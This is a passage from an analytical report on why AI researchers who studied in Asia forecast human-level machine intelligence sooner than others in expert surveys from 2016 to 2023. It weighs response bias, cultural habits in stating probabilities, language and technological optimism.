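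| Survey | Sample | Definition | Regions compared | Published gap | Everyone else ÷ Asia (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors; 211 forecasts with a known region | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Asia and North America | 30 and 74 years; ratio of 2.9 in the regression (1.9 to 4.3) | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| September 2019 to March 2020 | NeurIPS and ICML authors; 289 forecasts | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid person | Asia and North America | Ratio of 1.6 in the regression (1.0 to 2.5); does not survive correction for multiple comparisons | 1.5 |
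| June–August 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors; 461 forecasts | As in 2016 | Asia and North America | Asia "significantly sooner"; no size given | Unknown |
| October 2023 | Authors from six venues; 1,609 forecasts with a known region | As in 2016 | Asia and all other regions combined | 11 years | 1.6 |

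## Could the gap come from who answered?

The share of invited authors who responded fell from 21% in 2016 to 20% in 2019, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. If researchers from one region reply less often than others, that region gets too little weight in the pooled forecast, but its own forecast doesn't change. Non-response can create a gap between regions only if the people who reply hold unusual views for their region. This is harder to check than response rates, because nobody knows what the researchers who didn't reply think.

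### Did researchers from Asia reply less often?

For 2016 and 2019, the survey teams looked up where a sample of non-respondents earned their first degrees. Zhang and colleagues made the same comparison for the 2016 respondents they contacted again in 2019. The last two columns of the table are estimates, calculated from the regional shares and each survey's overall response rate.

| Survey | Respondents who studied in Asia | Non-respondents who studied in Asia | Response rate, Asia | Response rate, North America |
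|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30.5% | 34.3% | 20% | 24% |
| 2019, new contacts | 39% | 43% | 18% | 21% |
| 2019, people from the 2016 survey | 14% | 29% | 13% | 32% |

The 2016 difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.28), but with about 400 people in each group, the true difference could be as large as ten percentage points. The largest difference, among the people contacted a second time, is significant on its own but not in a regression that Zhang and colleagues ran with other traits included. That regression had separate terms for region and for American and Chinese degrees, which overlap, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

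Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 "people in Asia" were 84% as likely to respond as the average invited author. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says this means people who had studied in Asia, though the phrase could also refer to where people lived. If the *FAQ* is right, they were about three quarters as likely to respond as everyone else, because the average includes them.

All these comparisons point the same way, so researchers from Asia probably do reply somewhat less often. AI Impacts correctly infers that an unbiased survey would give earlier dates for human-level AI, but the correction is small. If, in 2023, researchers from Asia expected HLMI in about 18 years and everyone else in about 29, as estimated earlier, giving Asia its proper weight would move the pooled forecast less than a year earlier and leave the 11-year gap unchanged.

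### What would the silent researchers have to think?

No survey has measured the views of the people who did not reply, but one can calculate how different those views would have to be for the gap to vanish. In 2016, the Asian respondents' average forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years. Suppose, for illustration, that the North American respondents gave it a 35% chance within the same period. With a response rate of 21%, North American researchers as a whole would match the Asian figure if

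0.21 × 35% + 0.79 × *x* = 50%

where *x* is the average probability among those who stayed silent. The solution is about 54%. The assumed 35% matters little, since 25% would give 57% and 40% would give 53%.

The arithmetic alone can't rule out response bias as the whole explanation. To account for the gap, the North Americans who didn't respond would only have to hold roughly the views that the Asian respondents expressed. If the response rate had been 60%, they would have had to average 72.5%, which would be much harder to believe.

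This explanation is less plausible as a description of how people behave. If North American researchers were either believers, who give HLMI an 80% chance within 30 years, or sceptics, who give it 20%, an average of 35% among respondents would mean that a quarter of them were believers. For all the region's researchers to average 50%, half would have to be believers. Sceptics would then have to be three times as likely to reply as believers, with response rates of about 32% and 11%. If the two groups held even more extreme views, a factor of two might be enough.

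This explanation works only if the same thing didn't happen in Asia. Otherwise the Asian forecast would be too late as well, and much of the gap would remain after correcting both. The gap could also come from the opposite bias, if believers from Asia were unusually keen to reply. To bring the Asian average down to 35%, the researchers from Asia who didn't reply would have to average 31%, and in the two-type example believers would again have to be three times as likely to reply as sceptics. It isn't obvious why an interest in the future of AI would make believers from Asia so keen to reply but not those from North America.

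### Did people's opinions affect whether they replied?

The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people had little information when deciding whether to take part. But it linked to earlier surveys, and the abstract of the 2016 paper mentions that Asian respondents expected human-level AI much sooner than North Americans did. A few people may therefore have known about the regional gap before they answered.

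AI Impacts estimates that about 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any. In 2023, 95% of respondents reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Selection could have had more effect in 2022, when Grace and colleagues recorded that only 73% finished. It could have had more still in 2019, when only 289 of 524 respondents gave usable forecasts of human-level AI. The regional comparison of respondents and non-respondents in 2019 covers all 524, so it doesn't test whether the 289 who gave forecasts were typical.

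Enthusiasts do not seem to have dominated the sample. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. The regional gap appeared in the 2019 survey too. That questionnaire also covered ethics, governance and researchers' immigration preferences, so an interest in timelines was probably less of a reason to complete it.

Recognising the organisers could affect who answered, and that effect could differ by region. AI Impacts has links to the AI safety community, which works on preventing harm from advanced AI, and suspects that people who studied in the United States are more likely to know of the organisation. But response rates hardly changed when it varied the logos and affiliations in its 2022 invitations, though this was an informal trial in which other parts of the invitation also varied. In 2019, familiarity with AI safety had no detectable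 effect on timelines, so a region's forecast would not obviously shift if the survey attracted or deterred people who know the field.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from the 2016 respondents whom Zhang and colleagues contacted again, because their earlier forecasts were on record. The 49 who could be matched had a group forecast of 2062 in 2016, compared with 2058 for all respondents that year, so people with later timelines were slightly more likely to answer twice.

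The smaller share of researchers from Asia is enough to explain the four-year difference between 2058 and 2062. They made up about 32% of the 2016 respondents with a known region but only about 18% of those who replied again. If other researchers' timelines were 1.8 times as long as those of researchers from Asia, as estimated earlier for 2016, that change in the mix would lengthen a 42-year forecast to about 46 years. There is no sign that sceptics were more likely to reply than others from the same region. However, a test with 49 people could easily miss a real effect, and all of them had already answered once.

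### How much can the organisers' checks detect?

Grace and colleagues write that they found "no evidence suggesting strong participation bias" in 2023. Their main check compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents on gender, region, career start, citations and type of employer. This comparison shows which groups are underrepresented, but not whether the people in each group who replied think like those who did not. They state this limit more explicitly in their 2016 paper, which rules out a large bias from the traits they measured but not from others.

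AI Impacts has a better test but has used it only on a different question. Critics suspected that people worried about AI were more likely to reply to the survey, which would have inflated its estimates of extinction risk. AI Impacts looked at just the respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, since they are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about AI. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

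A similar test would work for timelines. If the regional gap came from believers in Asia eager to share their views, it should shrink or disappear among respondents who had hardly thought about when HLMI would arrive. None of the papers reports this comparison. AI Impacts also suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing how the results change. A higher payment should bring in people who would otherwise not have answered, and researchers could compare their forecasts by region.

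Until someone runs such tests, the organisers' conclusion is reasonable for the pooled results but only weakly supported for the regional gap.

### Payment and language

The organisers offered respondents a financial reward in 2016. In 2023, they first tested payment by offering $50 to 5% of the invited authors and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone.

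But not everyone could take the money. According to AI Impacts, the options of a gift card, a prepaid card or a charitable donation depended on the country of the respondent's internet address. The invitation warned that people in some countries could only choose a donation, but Grace and colleagues do not name those countries. If they included large Asian countries, the people who replied from there may have been unusually interested in the subject, and perhaps unusually optimistic about progress.

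This could explain only part of the gap, because the restrictions depended on where people were, not where they had studied. In the 2019 survey, 39% of respondents had studied in Asia but only 12% worked there, so the restrictions would have affected at most about a third of the Asian group. For everyone else's timelines to be 1.6 times as long as the Asian group's, that third would have to give timelines less than a quarter as long as other people's. The share working in Asia may have been larger in 2023, when the organisers added four venues, but the effect would still have to be very strong.

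The questionnaires were in English, which may have discouraged some people, presumably most often those working in Asia. The invited authors had all published in English, but that is a different task from estimating three probabilities for a carefully defined event. Yet in 2019 people working in Asia made up 12% of respondents and 12% of non-respondents, so neither language nor anything else seems to have made them less likely to reply than others.

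### Age, employer and other differences

Respondents differed from non-respondents more clearly in seniority, citations and whether they worked in industry than in region. In 2016, respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents, and had about 2,700 citations, compared with 4,500. In 2019, a third of respondents were still doing a PhD, compared with a fifth of non-respondents. In 2023, people in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average invited author, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely.

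A trait such as age or employer can create a regional gap only if it affects people's timelines and varies by region among respondents. The survey papers do not report how age or employer varied by region, but the gap remained in the 2016 and 2019 regressions, which both controlled for seniority and citations.

Only the 2019 regression included employer. In it, academics' timelines were 1.2 times as long as non-academics', a difference well within the margin of error, and the top of the 95% range was 1.7. Even if the true figure were 1.7 and the share of academics were 20 percentage points higher among North American respondents than among Asian ones, this would make North American timelines only about 11% longer.

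The published 11-year gap for 2023 compares the groups' forecasts without adjusting for other traits. An uneven mix of question formats is unlikely to have mattered, though. Because formats were assigned randomly and the groups were large, the share of people who got each format probably differed by no more than about five percentage points between regions. That would change the ratio between their timelines by less than 4%.

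Research area is harder to rule out as an explanation. If one region has more specialists in a fast-moving subject, its researchers might expect faster progress generally, and neither regression included the respondent's subject. Subject may matter little, since forecasts hardly differed between the AI experts and roboticists in Walsh's survey, or between the old and new venues in 2023. But neither comparison separates, for example, language specialists from vision specialists, and nobody has published timelines by both subject and region.

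### Selection before the invitation

Even a survey with a 100% response rate would cover only people who publish at leading machine learning conferences. Most of the Asian group had left Asia. People who move abroad to study machine learning may well have high hopes for it, while North Americans could enter the field without leaving home. If emigrants are more optimistic than colleagues who stayed, the regional gap would be real among conference authors but would not extend to researchers in Asia generally.

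Comparing respondents with non-respondents cannot reveal this kind of selection, because both groups had already published at these conferences. Adjusting for age or citations would not remove it. Detecting it would require a survey of researchers in Asia that did not recruit through these conferences, or at least a comparison between Asian-educated authors who stayed there and those who left.

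## Do people from different cultures judge and report probabilities differently?

Two researchers who hold the same view of AI could still give different dates, because each has to turn a vague expectation into numbers. If people educated in Asia and North America do this differently, part of the regional gap might not reflect different views of AI. Psychologists have looked for such differences since the 1970s, but they tested students and some office workers, not AI researchers. AI researchers use probability in their work, so they may answer differently.

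### Overconfidence in China, Japan and the United States

Early studies by the psychologists Lawrence Phillips and George Wright found that people from Southeast Asia were more overconfident than British people, meaning that their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by a wider margin. This was true whether they answered in English or in their own language.

Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989) extended the comparison to China, Japan and the United States in *Probability Judgment Accuracy*. They asked 62 people in Beijing, mostly psychology students, and 44 students at the University of Michigan the same 29 questions, such as whether potatoes grow better in cool or warm climates. Participants chose one of two answers and said how sure they were, from 50% to 100%. The median participant's confidence exceeded their accuracy by 13 percentage points in the Chinese group and 7 in the American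 group. The Chinese participants said they were 100% sure of almost half their answers, and about 83% of those answers were right.

The two groups' probabilities were about equally accurate overall, though (Brier scores of 0.226 and 0.220), because the Chinese participants were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The 92 Japanese students whom Yates and colleagues tested resembled the Americans, with a median overconfidence of 8 points, so the Chinese participants' greater overconfidence is not a general East Asian trait.

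Another of their experiments was much closer to the AI surveys, because it used almost the fixed-probabilities format. For each of 20 quantities, students gave a value that they thought the true figure had a 1% chance of falling at or below, then did the same for 10%, 50%, 99% and several other probabilities. The truth should fall outside a person's 1% to 99% range only 2% of the time. For future quantities, such as the temperature a few days later, it fell outside 53% of the time for the Chinese students and 41% for the Americans. If both groups' central guesses were equally good and their errors followed a bell curve, the Chinese students' ranges were about a quarter narrower than the Americans'.

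Narrower ranges can change the year in which a group's average forecast reaches 50%, even though they don't change any individual's 50% year. For the three forecasters with medians of 20, 30 and 400 years, the average reached 50% at about 44 years. If all three were certain of their dates, it would reach 50% at 30 years, because two of the three would then give a probability of 100%. If each curve were instead a quarter narrower relative to its mean, the average would reach 50% at about 40 years.

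So overconfidence could make the Asian aggregate forecast somewhat earlier. It can't explain the gap in the regressions, which compare individuals' own 50% years.

### Later studies of confidence

In *Cultural Differences in Overconfidence*, Moore, Dev and Goncharova (2018) separated three kinds of overconfidence. They found no systematic cultural difference in how much people overestimated their performance or their rank relative to others. But people from collectivistic cultures were more prone to overprecision, or being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, which would narrow a forecast. Moore and colleagues' journal article *Overconfidence Across Cultures* (2018) describes earlier research on cultural differences as conflicting.

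The results seem to depend on the task. *The Cultural Differences in Overconfidence* (Ye, Liu and Xu, 2018), a Chinese review of the research, reports that East Asians are consistently more overconfident than Westerners on general-knowledge questions. The difference disappears or reverses in studies that use realistic situations. *Overconfidence in memory of brand information* (2001) reports that Chinese participants were not overconfident about how accurately they remembered brands. Forecasting AI has little in common with answering general-knowledge questions, so the results on those questions may not apply.

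Burns and Luo (2014), in *Over/Under Confidence*, tested 774 students at the University of Sydney, who all answered in English. Those whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean were in a situation more like that of the many Asian-educated researchers who work abroad. On questions with two options, they were 66% confident on average and 65% correct, while native English speakers were 72% confident and 76% correct. They were more confident relative to their accuracy than the native speakers, but they stated lower probabilities. In the fixed-years format, people would have to state higher probabilities to produce earlier dates for human-level AI.

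### Expecting change

Ji, Nisbett and Su (2001), in *Culture, Change, and Prediction*, studied what people expect to happen rather than how sure they are. They gave four short stories to 63 students at Peking University and 56 at the University of Michigan and asked how likely a change was, such as a couple breaking up after graduation or a student from a poor family becoming rich. On average across the four stories, the Chinese students put the chance of change at 56% and the Americans at 36%.

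That difference is large enough to matter. If two people gave those figures as the chance of HLMI within 40 years, exponential curves through their answers would reach 50% after 34 and 62 years. The second is 1.8 times the first, about the same as the estimated ratio of everyone else's timeline to Asia's in 2016. But there is no obvious reason for expectations about romance and chess to carry over to technology. A higher number also meant more change in all four stories, so the Chinese students might simply have tended to give higher numbers.

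Other experiments by Ji and colleagues suggest the opposite. The researchers showed Chinese and American students graphs with three points, such as the growth rate of the world economy in three different years. Some students estimated the chance that the trend would continue, and others drew the next two points. The Chinese students expected the trend to slow down or reverse more often than the Americans did, and the difference was greatest when the trend was accelerating.

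In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, about two thirds of AI researchers said their field had progressed faster in the second half of their career than in the first. Someone who expects accelerating trends to slow should therefore give a *later* date for HLMI.

The experiments are therefore consistent with a gap in either direction, depending on whether respondents see human-level AI as a departure from the present or as the continuation of a trend. This makes them weak support for a cultural explanation of the observed gap.

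These habits may also have weakened since 2001. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* describes an experiment in which Chinese students explained behaviour differently depending on whether they had seen images from Chinese or American culture. Researchers who have moved abroad and answer a questionnaire in English may not think about change the way students in Beijing did 25 years ago.

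### Preferring certain numbers

A response style is a habit of choosing a certain part of a scale whatever the question. A preference for the middle would raise low probabilities towards 50%, which alone could make forecast dates earlier, but it would also lower high probabilities and leave an average of 50% unchanged.

The Asian aggregate forecast in 2016 reached 50% at 30 years, well within the 10 to 40 years that the fixed-years format covered. If all the Asian respondents had moved their answers part of the way towards 50%, their average without that shift would also have been 50% at about 30 years. A preference for the ends of the scale would make individual curves steeper, with much the same effect as overconfidence.

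A habit of giving high numbers would make the predicted dates earlier in the fixed-years format, where respondents give a probability, and later in the fixed-probabilities format, where they give a number of years.

The 2023 survey contains a faint sign that people who studied in Asia have a habit of giving higher numbers. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, the median answer was 10% among people who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe. But when respondents divided 100% among five outcomes of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad, the median for the worst was 5% in every region. A habit of giving high numbers would have less effect on answers that must add up to 100%. Still, 5% and 10% are both popular round numbers, so a small difference of opinion could also have produced this result.

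### Comparing the predictions with the surveys

Each habit would affect the survey answers differently.

| Habit | A person's 50% year | Spread of a person's forecast | Question format | Near milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overprecision | Unchanged | Narrower | Both | Also narrower |
| Preferring the middle | Little change on average | Wider | Fixed-years | Also wider |
| Giving high numbers | Earlier or later | No clear effect | Opposite effects in the two formats | Also affected |
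| Expecting change | Earlier | No clear effect | Both | Also earlier |
| Expecting accelerating trends to slow | Later | No clear effect | Both | Less affected, since the trend has less time to slow |

Researchers from Asia gave earlier dates. Of these habits, only expecting change or preferring high numbers would readily produce that result. Either habit should also have affected the forecasts for particular jobs, yet in 2016 respondents from the two regions almost agreed about truck drivers. They can't have agreed because that milestone seemed near, since they disagreed about retail sales, which respondents from Asia thought was just as close.

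Chinese habits of judging or reporting probabilities are an even less likely explanation. The 2016 forecast was 28 years for respondents who had studied in China and 30 for the whole Asian group, just under half of whom had studied outside China. The forecast for those others must have been in the low thirties for the combined curve to reach 50% at 30 years. Most of them had studied in India, where neither Yates and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues tested anyone.

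Nobody seems to have published the regional gap separately for the two question formats. The 2016 and 2019 regressions controlled for format, but that doesn't show whether the gap was equally large in both.

The published ratios make it hard to believe that the gap comes from one format alone. North American timelines were 2.9 times as long as Asian ones in the 2016 regression and 1.6 times as long in the 2019 one. About half the respondents got each format, so if one format showed no gap, the difference in logarithms would have to be twice as large in the other, which means squaring the ratio. In the fixed-years format, North American timelines would then have had to be about eight times as long as Asian ones in 2016 (3.6 times at the low end of the 95% range) and 2.6 times as long in 2019. If the cause were a habit of giving high numbers, its effect in that format would have to be even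 larger, because the same habit would reverse the gap in the fixed-probabilities format.

The 2023 data would allow a much better test, because about 800 respondents with a known region should have received each format. If other respondents' timelines were 1.6 times as long as Asian respondents' in one format and equally long in the other, the difference between the formats would be almost five standard errors, assuming answers vary as much as Adamczewski reports.

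One could also use the same data to test for overprecision, by dividing each person's 90% year by their 10% year in the fixed-probabilities format and comparing this ratio between regions. The published curves are not enough for this, because a group curve may be wide either because each person is uncertain or because people disagree. One could test whether respondents from Asia expect accelerating trends to slow by comparing regional answers to the survey's questions about explosive progress after HLMI. All these comparisons require individual answers linked to undergraduate region.

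### Could language have lowered the bar?

The usual Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Tongyong* means "for general use", so the phrase can also refer to general-purpose AI, a system that handles many kinds of task without matching people at every one. Someone who understands the term that way would reasonably expect such a system soon, or think it already exists.

But the survey respondents did not see this term. They read an English question that defined HLMI, so the ambiguity could only have mattered if people skimmed the definition and answered about a more familiar idea. It also would not explain the early dates given by respondents who had studied in India.

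More broadly, people reading in a second language may miss demanding words such as "every" and "unaided". That should also have affected many Europeans, yet their timelines in 2016 were longer than those of respondents from Asia. If respondents from Asia had been imagining an easier goal than everyone else, the gap should also have narrowed in 2019, when Zhang and colleagues gave everyone an easier definition, and widened again when the harder one returned. As a ratio, the gap shrank somewhat in 2019 but hardly grew again by 2023, though the estimates are too rough to rule out a small effect.

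The organisers could look for regional differences in standards in the answers they already have. Before the 2023 question about the full automation of labor, Grace and colleagues asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Computing and mathematical jobs were the most common choice, with 91 answers, followed by scientific jobs with 77. If people from one region mostly named jobs that seem easier to automate, they may have been using a lower standard for full automation. A more direct test would be to randomly assign Chinese-speaking researchers to an English or a Chinese version of the HLMI question, with the full definition in both, and compare the dates they give.

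## Is optimism about technology the reason?

There is good evidence that people in China and several other Asian countries view AI more favourably than people in North America. This could explain the regional gap if researchers absorb the attitudes of the society they grew up in, and if liking the prospect of advanced AI leads them to expect it sooner. The evidence for both of these assumptions is much weaker.

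### How do people in different countries view AI?

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, presents the results, along with figures for China that Ipsos supplied separately. Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited". Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half of respondents said AI made them nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous.

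Attitudes vary within Asia, though. Stanford HAI notes that Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement with the Ipsos statements. Only 32% of Japanese respondents trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, almost the same as the 31% in the United States. In India, the share of people who are nervous about AI rose by 14 percentage points in a year, the largest increase in any country, while the share who are excited rose by only 2.

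The answers also depend on the question. More than 60% of people in Japan, South Korea and India expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while about two thirds of Americans and Canadians expected it to eliminate jobs.

The Ipsos results may exaggerate some of these differences. Ipsos recruits mostly online, and in poorer countries online samples contain too many young, urban and educated people. This matters less for a study of AI researchers, who mostly come from that group. People in some cultures may also agree more readily with any statement, but in China this tendency should have raised reported nervousness as well as excitement.

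The 2019 World Risk Poll avoids both problems, because interviewers reached people by telephone or in person and asked them to choose between two answers. They asked 154,195 people in 142 countries whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions" would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. According to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020), 47% of North Americans and 43% of Europeans expected mostly harm, compared with 25% in Southeast Asia, 11% in East Asia and 9% in China. We can learn little about Japan from the East Asian figure, since most people in the region live in China.

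University teachers show a similar divide. In 2026, the Digital Education Council published a survey of 18,114 faculty members in 35 countries. KU Center for Teaching Excellence's *Worldwide, faculty express optimism about AI; in the U.S., not so much* reports that 57% of faculty in the Asia-Pacific region were excited about generative AI making learning more effective, compared with 26% in the United States and Canada. In the United States and Canada, 55% thought generative AI threatens human intellectual development, compared with 35% worldwide. But the respondents teach every subject, and they were mostly thinking about their own classrooms. The survey also groups them by where they work, whereas most of the conference authors with Asian first degrees had left Asia.

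Students at China's leading universities are a closer match to AI researchers, since many future researchers take their first degrees there. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Of these, 80% agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, and 7.5% disagreed.

### Do researchers share the public mood?

AI researchers in the United States are much more positive about AI than the general public. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts, whom it found among authors and presenters at AI conferences. 73% of the experts but only 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. For the economy the figures were 69% and 21%, and for medical care 84% and 44%.

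So researchers in a country with a wary public aren't necessarily wary themselves. American researchers could still be less positive than Chinese ones, even if both groups are more positive than the public in their own countries. The Pew survey can't test this, because it covered only experts in the United States, and many of them presumably took their first degrees elsewhere.

The 2023 ESPAI survey allows a more direct comparison. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The table gives the median probability for each outcome, so each row need not add up to 100%.

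| Undergraduate region | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Other | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% |

Researchers who had studied in Asia were somewhat more hopeful, as they would have to be if optimism were the reason, but the regions differ by only five percentage points on three of the outcomes and not at all on the other two. People in industry differed from academics by nearly as much on the good outcomes, with medians of 12.75% for extremely good and 30% for on balance good, compared with 10% and 25%. The large differences between the Chinese and American publics seem mostly absent among researchers.

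The "other" row also counts against the argument. Most of these respondents were probably European, and they gave the highest probability of any group to an outcome that is bad on balance. If more pessimistic people expect HLMI later, Europeans should have had the longest timelines, but in 2016 their timelines were clearly shorter than North Americans'.

"Optimism" also fits badly with the estimates of extinction risk. Respondents who had studied in Asia had higher hopes for HLMI, but they also gave a higher median risk of extinction (10%) than those who had studied in North America (5%).

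Shorter timelines are too small an effect to explain the higher extinction estimate. They could raise it somewhat, because the extinction questions did not tell people to assume that HLMI will exist, and one version asked only about the next 100 years. Someone who expects HLMI sooner therefore has reason to give a higher probability. But if we assume exponential curves with the medians estimated earlier, 18 years for Asia and 29 for everyone else, the chance of HLMI within a century is 98% for Asia and 91% for everyone else. That difference would raise an extinction estimate of 5% to about 5.4%, not to 10%.

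Individual researchers also often combine hope and fear, so a single scale from optimist to pessimist leaves out much of what they expect. In 2023, 64% gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. About two thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

### Do hopeful researchers expect HLMI sooner?

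The 2019 survey is the only one of the four for which anyone has published a test of this link. Zhang and colleagues asked the same question about five outcomes and turned each person's answers into a score:

score = 2*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₄ − 2*p*₅

Here *p*₁ is the probability of an extremely good outcome, *p*₂ of one that is good on balance, and so on down to *p*₅ for extremely bad. The neutral outcome has zero weight. Scores range from −2 (certain that the outcome will be extremely bad) to 2 (certain that it will be extremely good). The typical score was 0.59, about halfway between neutral and good on balance.

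In the regression on timelines, a one-point increase in this score was associated with a timeline about 3% shorter (coefficient −0.028, standard error 0.123). The 95% range runs from 24% shorter to 24% longer, so the results show no sign of a link but don't rule out a moderate one.

Even a moderate link between optimism and shorter timelines would not explain much of the regional gap, because researchers from the two regions differ so little in optimism. If each row of medians from 2023 is scaled up to total 100%, the optimism score is 0.50 for Asia and 0.27 for North America, a difference of 0.23 points. With a coefficient of −0.27, the end of the 95% range most favorable to this explanation, that difference would make Asian timelines about 6% shorter. If the regions had differed twice as much in 2019, Asian timelines would have been about 12% shorter, compared with a measured gap of almost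 40% that year.

This calculation assumes that Zhang and colleagues entered the score in its original units. If they expressed it in standard deviations, as they seem to have done with seniority, the 6% would probably be closer to 10%.

The result still doesn't refute every version of the argument. Good and bad outcomes cancel out in the score, so a person who gives 50% to extremely good and 50% to extremely bad scores 0, as does a person who is certain that HLMI will make little difference. The first person evidently expects a far more powerful technology, and might well expect it sooner, but the two are identical in the regression. The answers are also noisy, since people had to choose five percentages for a question many of them had hardly considered. Random error in a predictor usually pulls its coefficient towards zero, so the true link could be stronger than the estimate.

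*Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports a University College London survey of AI researchers from the summer of 2024. Respondents who believed AGI to be inevitable were more likely to see more benefits than risks in AI and to favour fast development, according to Tech Brew (2025). But someone can believe AGI is inevitable and still expect it to take a century. People may also come to accept AI because they think AGI is inevitable, rather than think it inevitable because they are optimistic about AI.

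### A wary public that expected AI soon

In 2018 the American public gave much earlier dates for human-level AI than researchers had, but it should have given later ones if wariness led people to expect slow progress. In a survey presented in *High-level machine intelligence*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, 2,000 Americans gave median estimates of a 54% chance that such AI would exist by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. GovAI combined the answers using the method from the 2016 survey of researchers, and the public's forecast reached 50% in 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers' forecast.

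The same Americans were slightly pessimistic about HLMI on average, at −0.17 on a scale from −2 to 2. About 34% expected its effect on humanity to be harmful, including 12% who thought it could be extremely bad. Just over a quarter expected it to be good, and only 5% extremely good. GovAI calculated an average of 0.08 for the researchers surveyed in 2016, while Zhang and colleagues later got 0.52 from the same survey. Whichever figure is right, the researchers were more hopeful than the public but expected HLMI decades later than the public did.

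GovAI used an easier definition than the 2016 survey. Machines only had to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. GovAI doubts that this explains the difference, because a 2017 pilot survey also produced early dates. But the pilot can't settle the question, since it asked about AI with the intelligence of an average person, which is also easier than the 2016 definition. The 2019 survey of researchers is a better check. Its definition was very close to the one GovAI gave the public, and its respondents still put the 50% date at 2060. Question format can't explain the difference either, because the public answered only in the fixed-years format, which usually produces later dates.

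Laypeople and researchers differ in much more than their hopes, above all in what they know about AI. There is a hint in the public data that technical knowledge matters more than optimism. People with experience of computer science or programming were more supportive of developing high-level machine intelligence than other Americans. Yet the 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering gave slightly later dates. Their median estimate was a 73% chance by 2068, rather than 88%. GovAI does not report whether hopeful people gave earlier dates than fearful people with the same education, which would be the most useful comparison.

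More recently, the American public has mostly expected slower progress than AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel compares the two groups on 68 forecasts, many of them about particular capabilities or the use of AI. Stanford HAI reports that on questions about capabilities, the public agreed with the experts only 9% of the time, and that when the two differed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases. The public did, however, give a higher chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The questions are too different from the 2018 ones to measure how far anyone's views moved. But Americans were wary of AI both times, and they expected faster progress than the experts in 2018 and mostly slower progress now, so wariness alone is a poor guide to the dates people give.

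### Could rapid change at home make people expect rapid progress?

Optimism about technology can mean expecting good outcomes or expecting fast progress, and a person can have either without the other. For example, someone who dreads human-level AI may still expect it within five years. Only the expectation of fast progress directly affects when someone expects human-level AI, and there is a plausible reason why people from much of Asia might hold it more strongly.

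Between 1986 and 2016, the lifetime of a researcher who was 30 in 2016, output per person rose roughly tenfold in China and nearly quadrupled in India, while it rose by about 60% in the United States and by about half in Japan. People who have watched cities, railways and mobile payments appear within a few years may find it easier to believe that machines could outperform people at everything within 30 years than people whose surroundings changed slowly.

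The Ipsos survey also asked whether AI products would profoundly change people's daily lives in the next three to five years, which is closer to this idea than its questions about excitement. More than 80% of respondents in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore agreed. All five countries' economies have grown quickly within living memory. Japan, where growth slowed sharply around 1990, had low rates of agreement across the survey.

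That is suggestive, but these countries differ in many other ways. The KU Center for Teaching Excellence says that countries with younger populations tend to be more optimistic about AI, although South Korea and Thailand are exceptions. Also, the Ipsos question is about products in daily life, which depend on how quickly people adopt them, while the HLMI question is only about feasibility.

The researcher surveys only partly fit the idea that optimism about technology explains the difference. Such optimism would match the short timelines that respondents from both China and India gave in 2016. It would also be compatible with the same people expecting HLMI early and rating the risk of extinction highly, since someone can believe technology will advance quickly without believing it will turn out well.

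But growth cannot explain why Europeans gave shorter timelines than North Americans in 2016, because Western Europe, at least, had changed no faster than the United States. If a general expectation of rapid change explained the regional differences, the regions would probably also have disagreed more about truck drivers. The psychologists' experiments on how Chinese students expect things to change gave mixed results.

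Nobody seems to have tested directly whether growing up amid rapid economic change shortens researchers' AI timelines. Researchers who studied in Japan would make a good test, because Japan is in Asia but has had slow growth for decades. If growth is the cause, their timelines should be closer to those of North Americans than to those of their Chinese colleagues. Comparing about 35 Japanese respondents with a few hundred Chinese ones would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference if Japanese timelines were 1.6 times as long as Chinese ones and individual answers varied as much as Adamczewski found in the 2023 data. The 2023 survey had more than 600 respondents with Asian first degrees and may include enough from Japan, but Grace and colleagues have not published timelines by country.

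## Do researchers working in China expect human-level AI sooner?

The regional gap in forecasts mostly reflects the views of researchers who left Asia, because the surveys grouped people by where they earned their first degree and most of the Asian group worked elsewhere. Researchers who stayed have different colleagues and employers, and may have different timelines for human-level AI.

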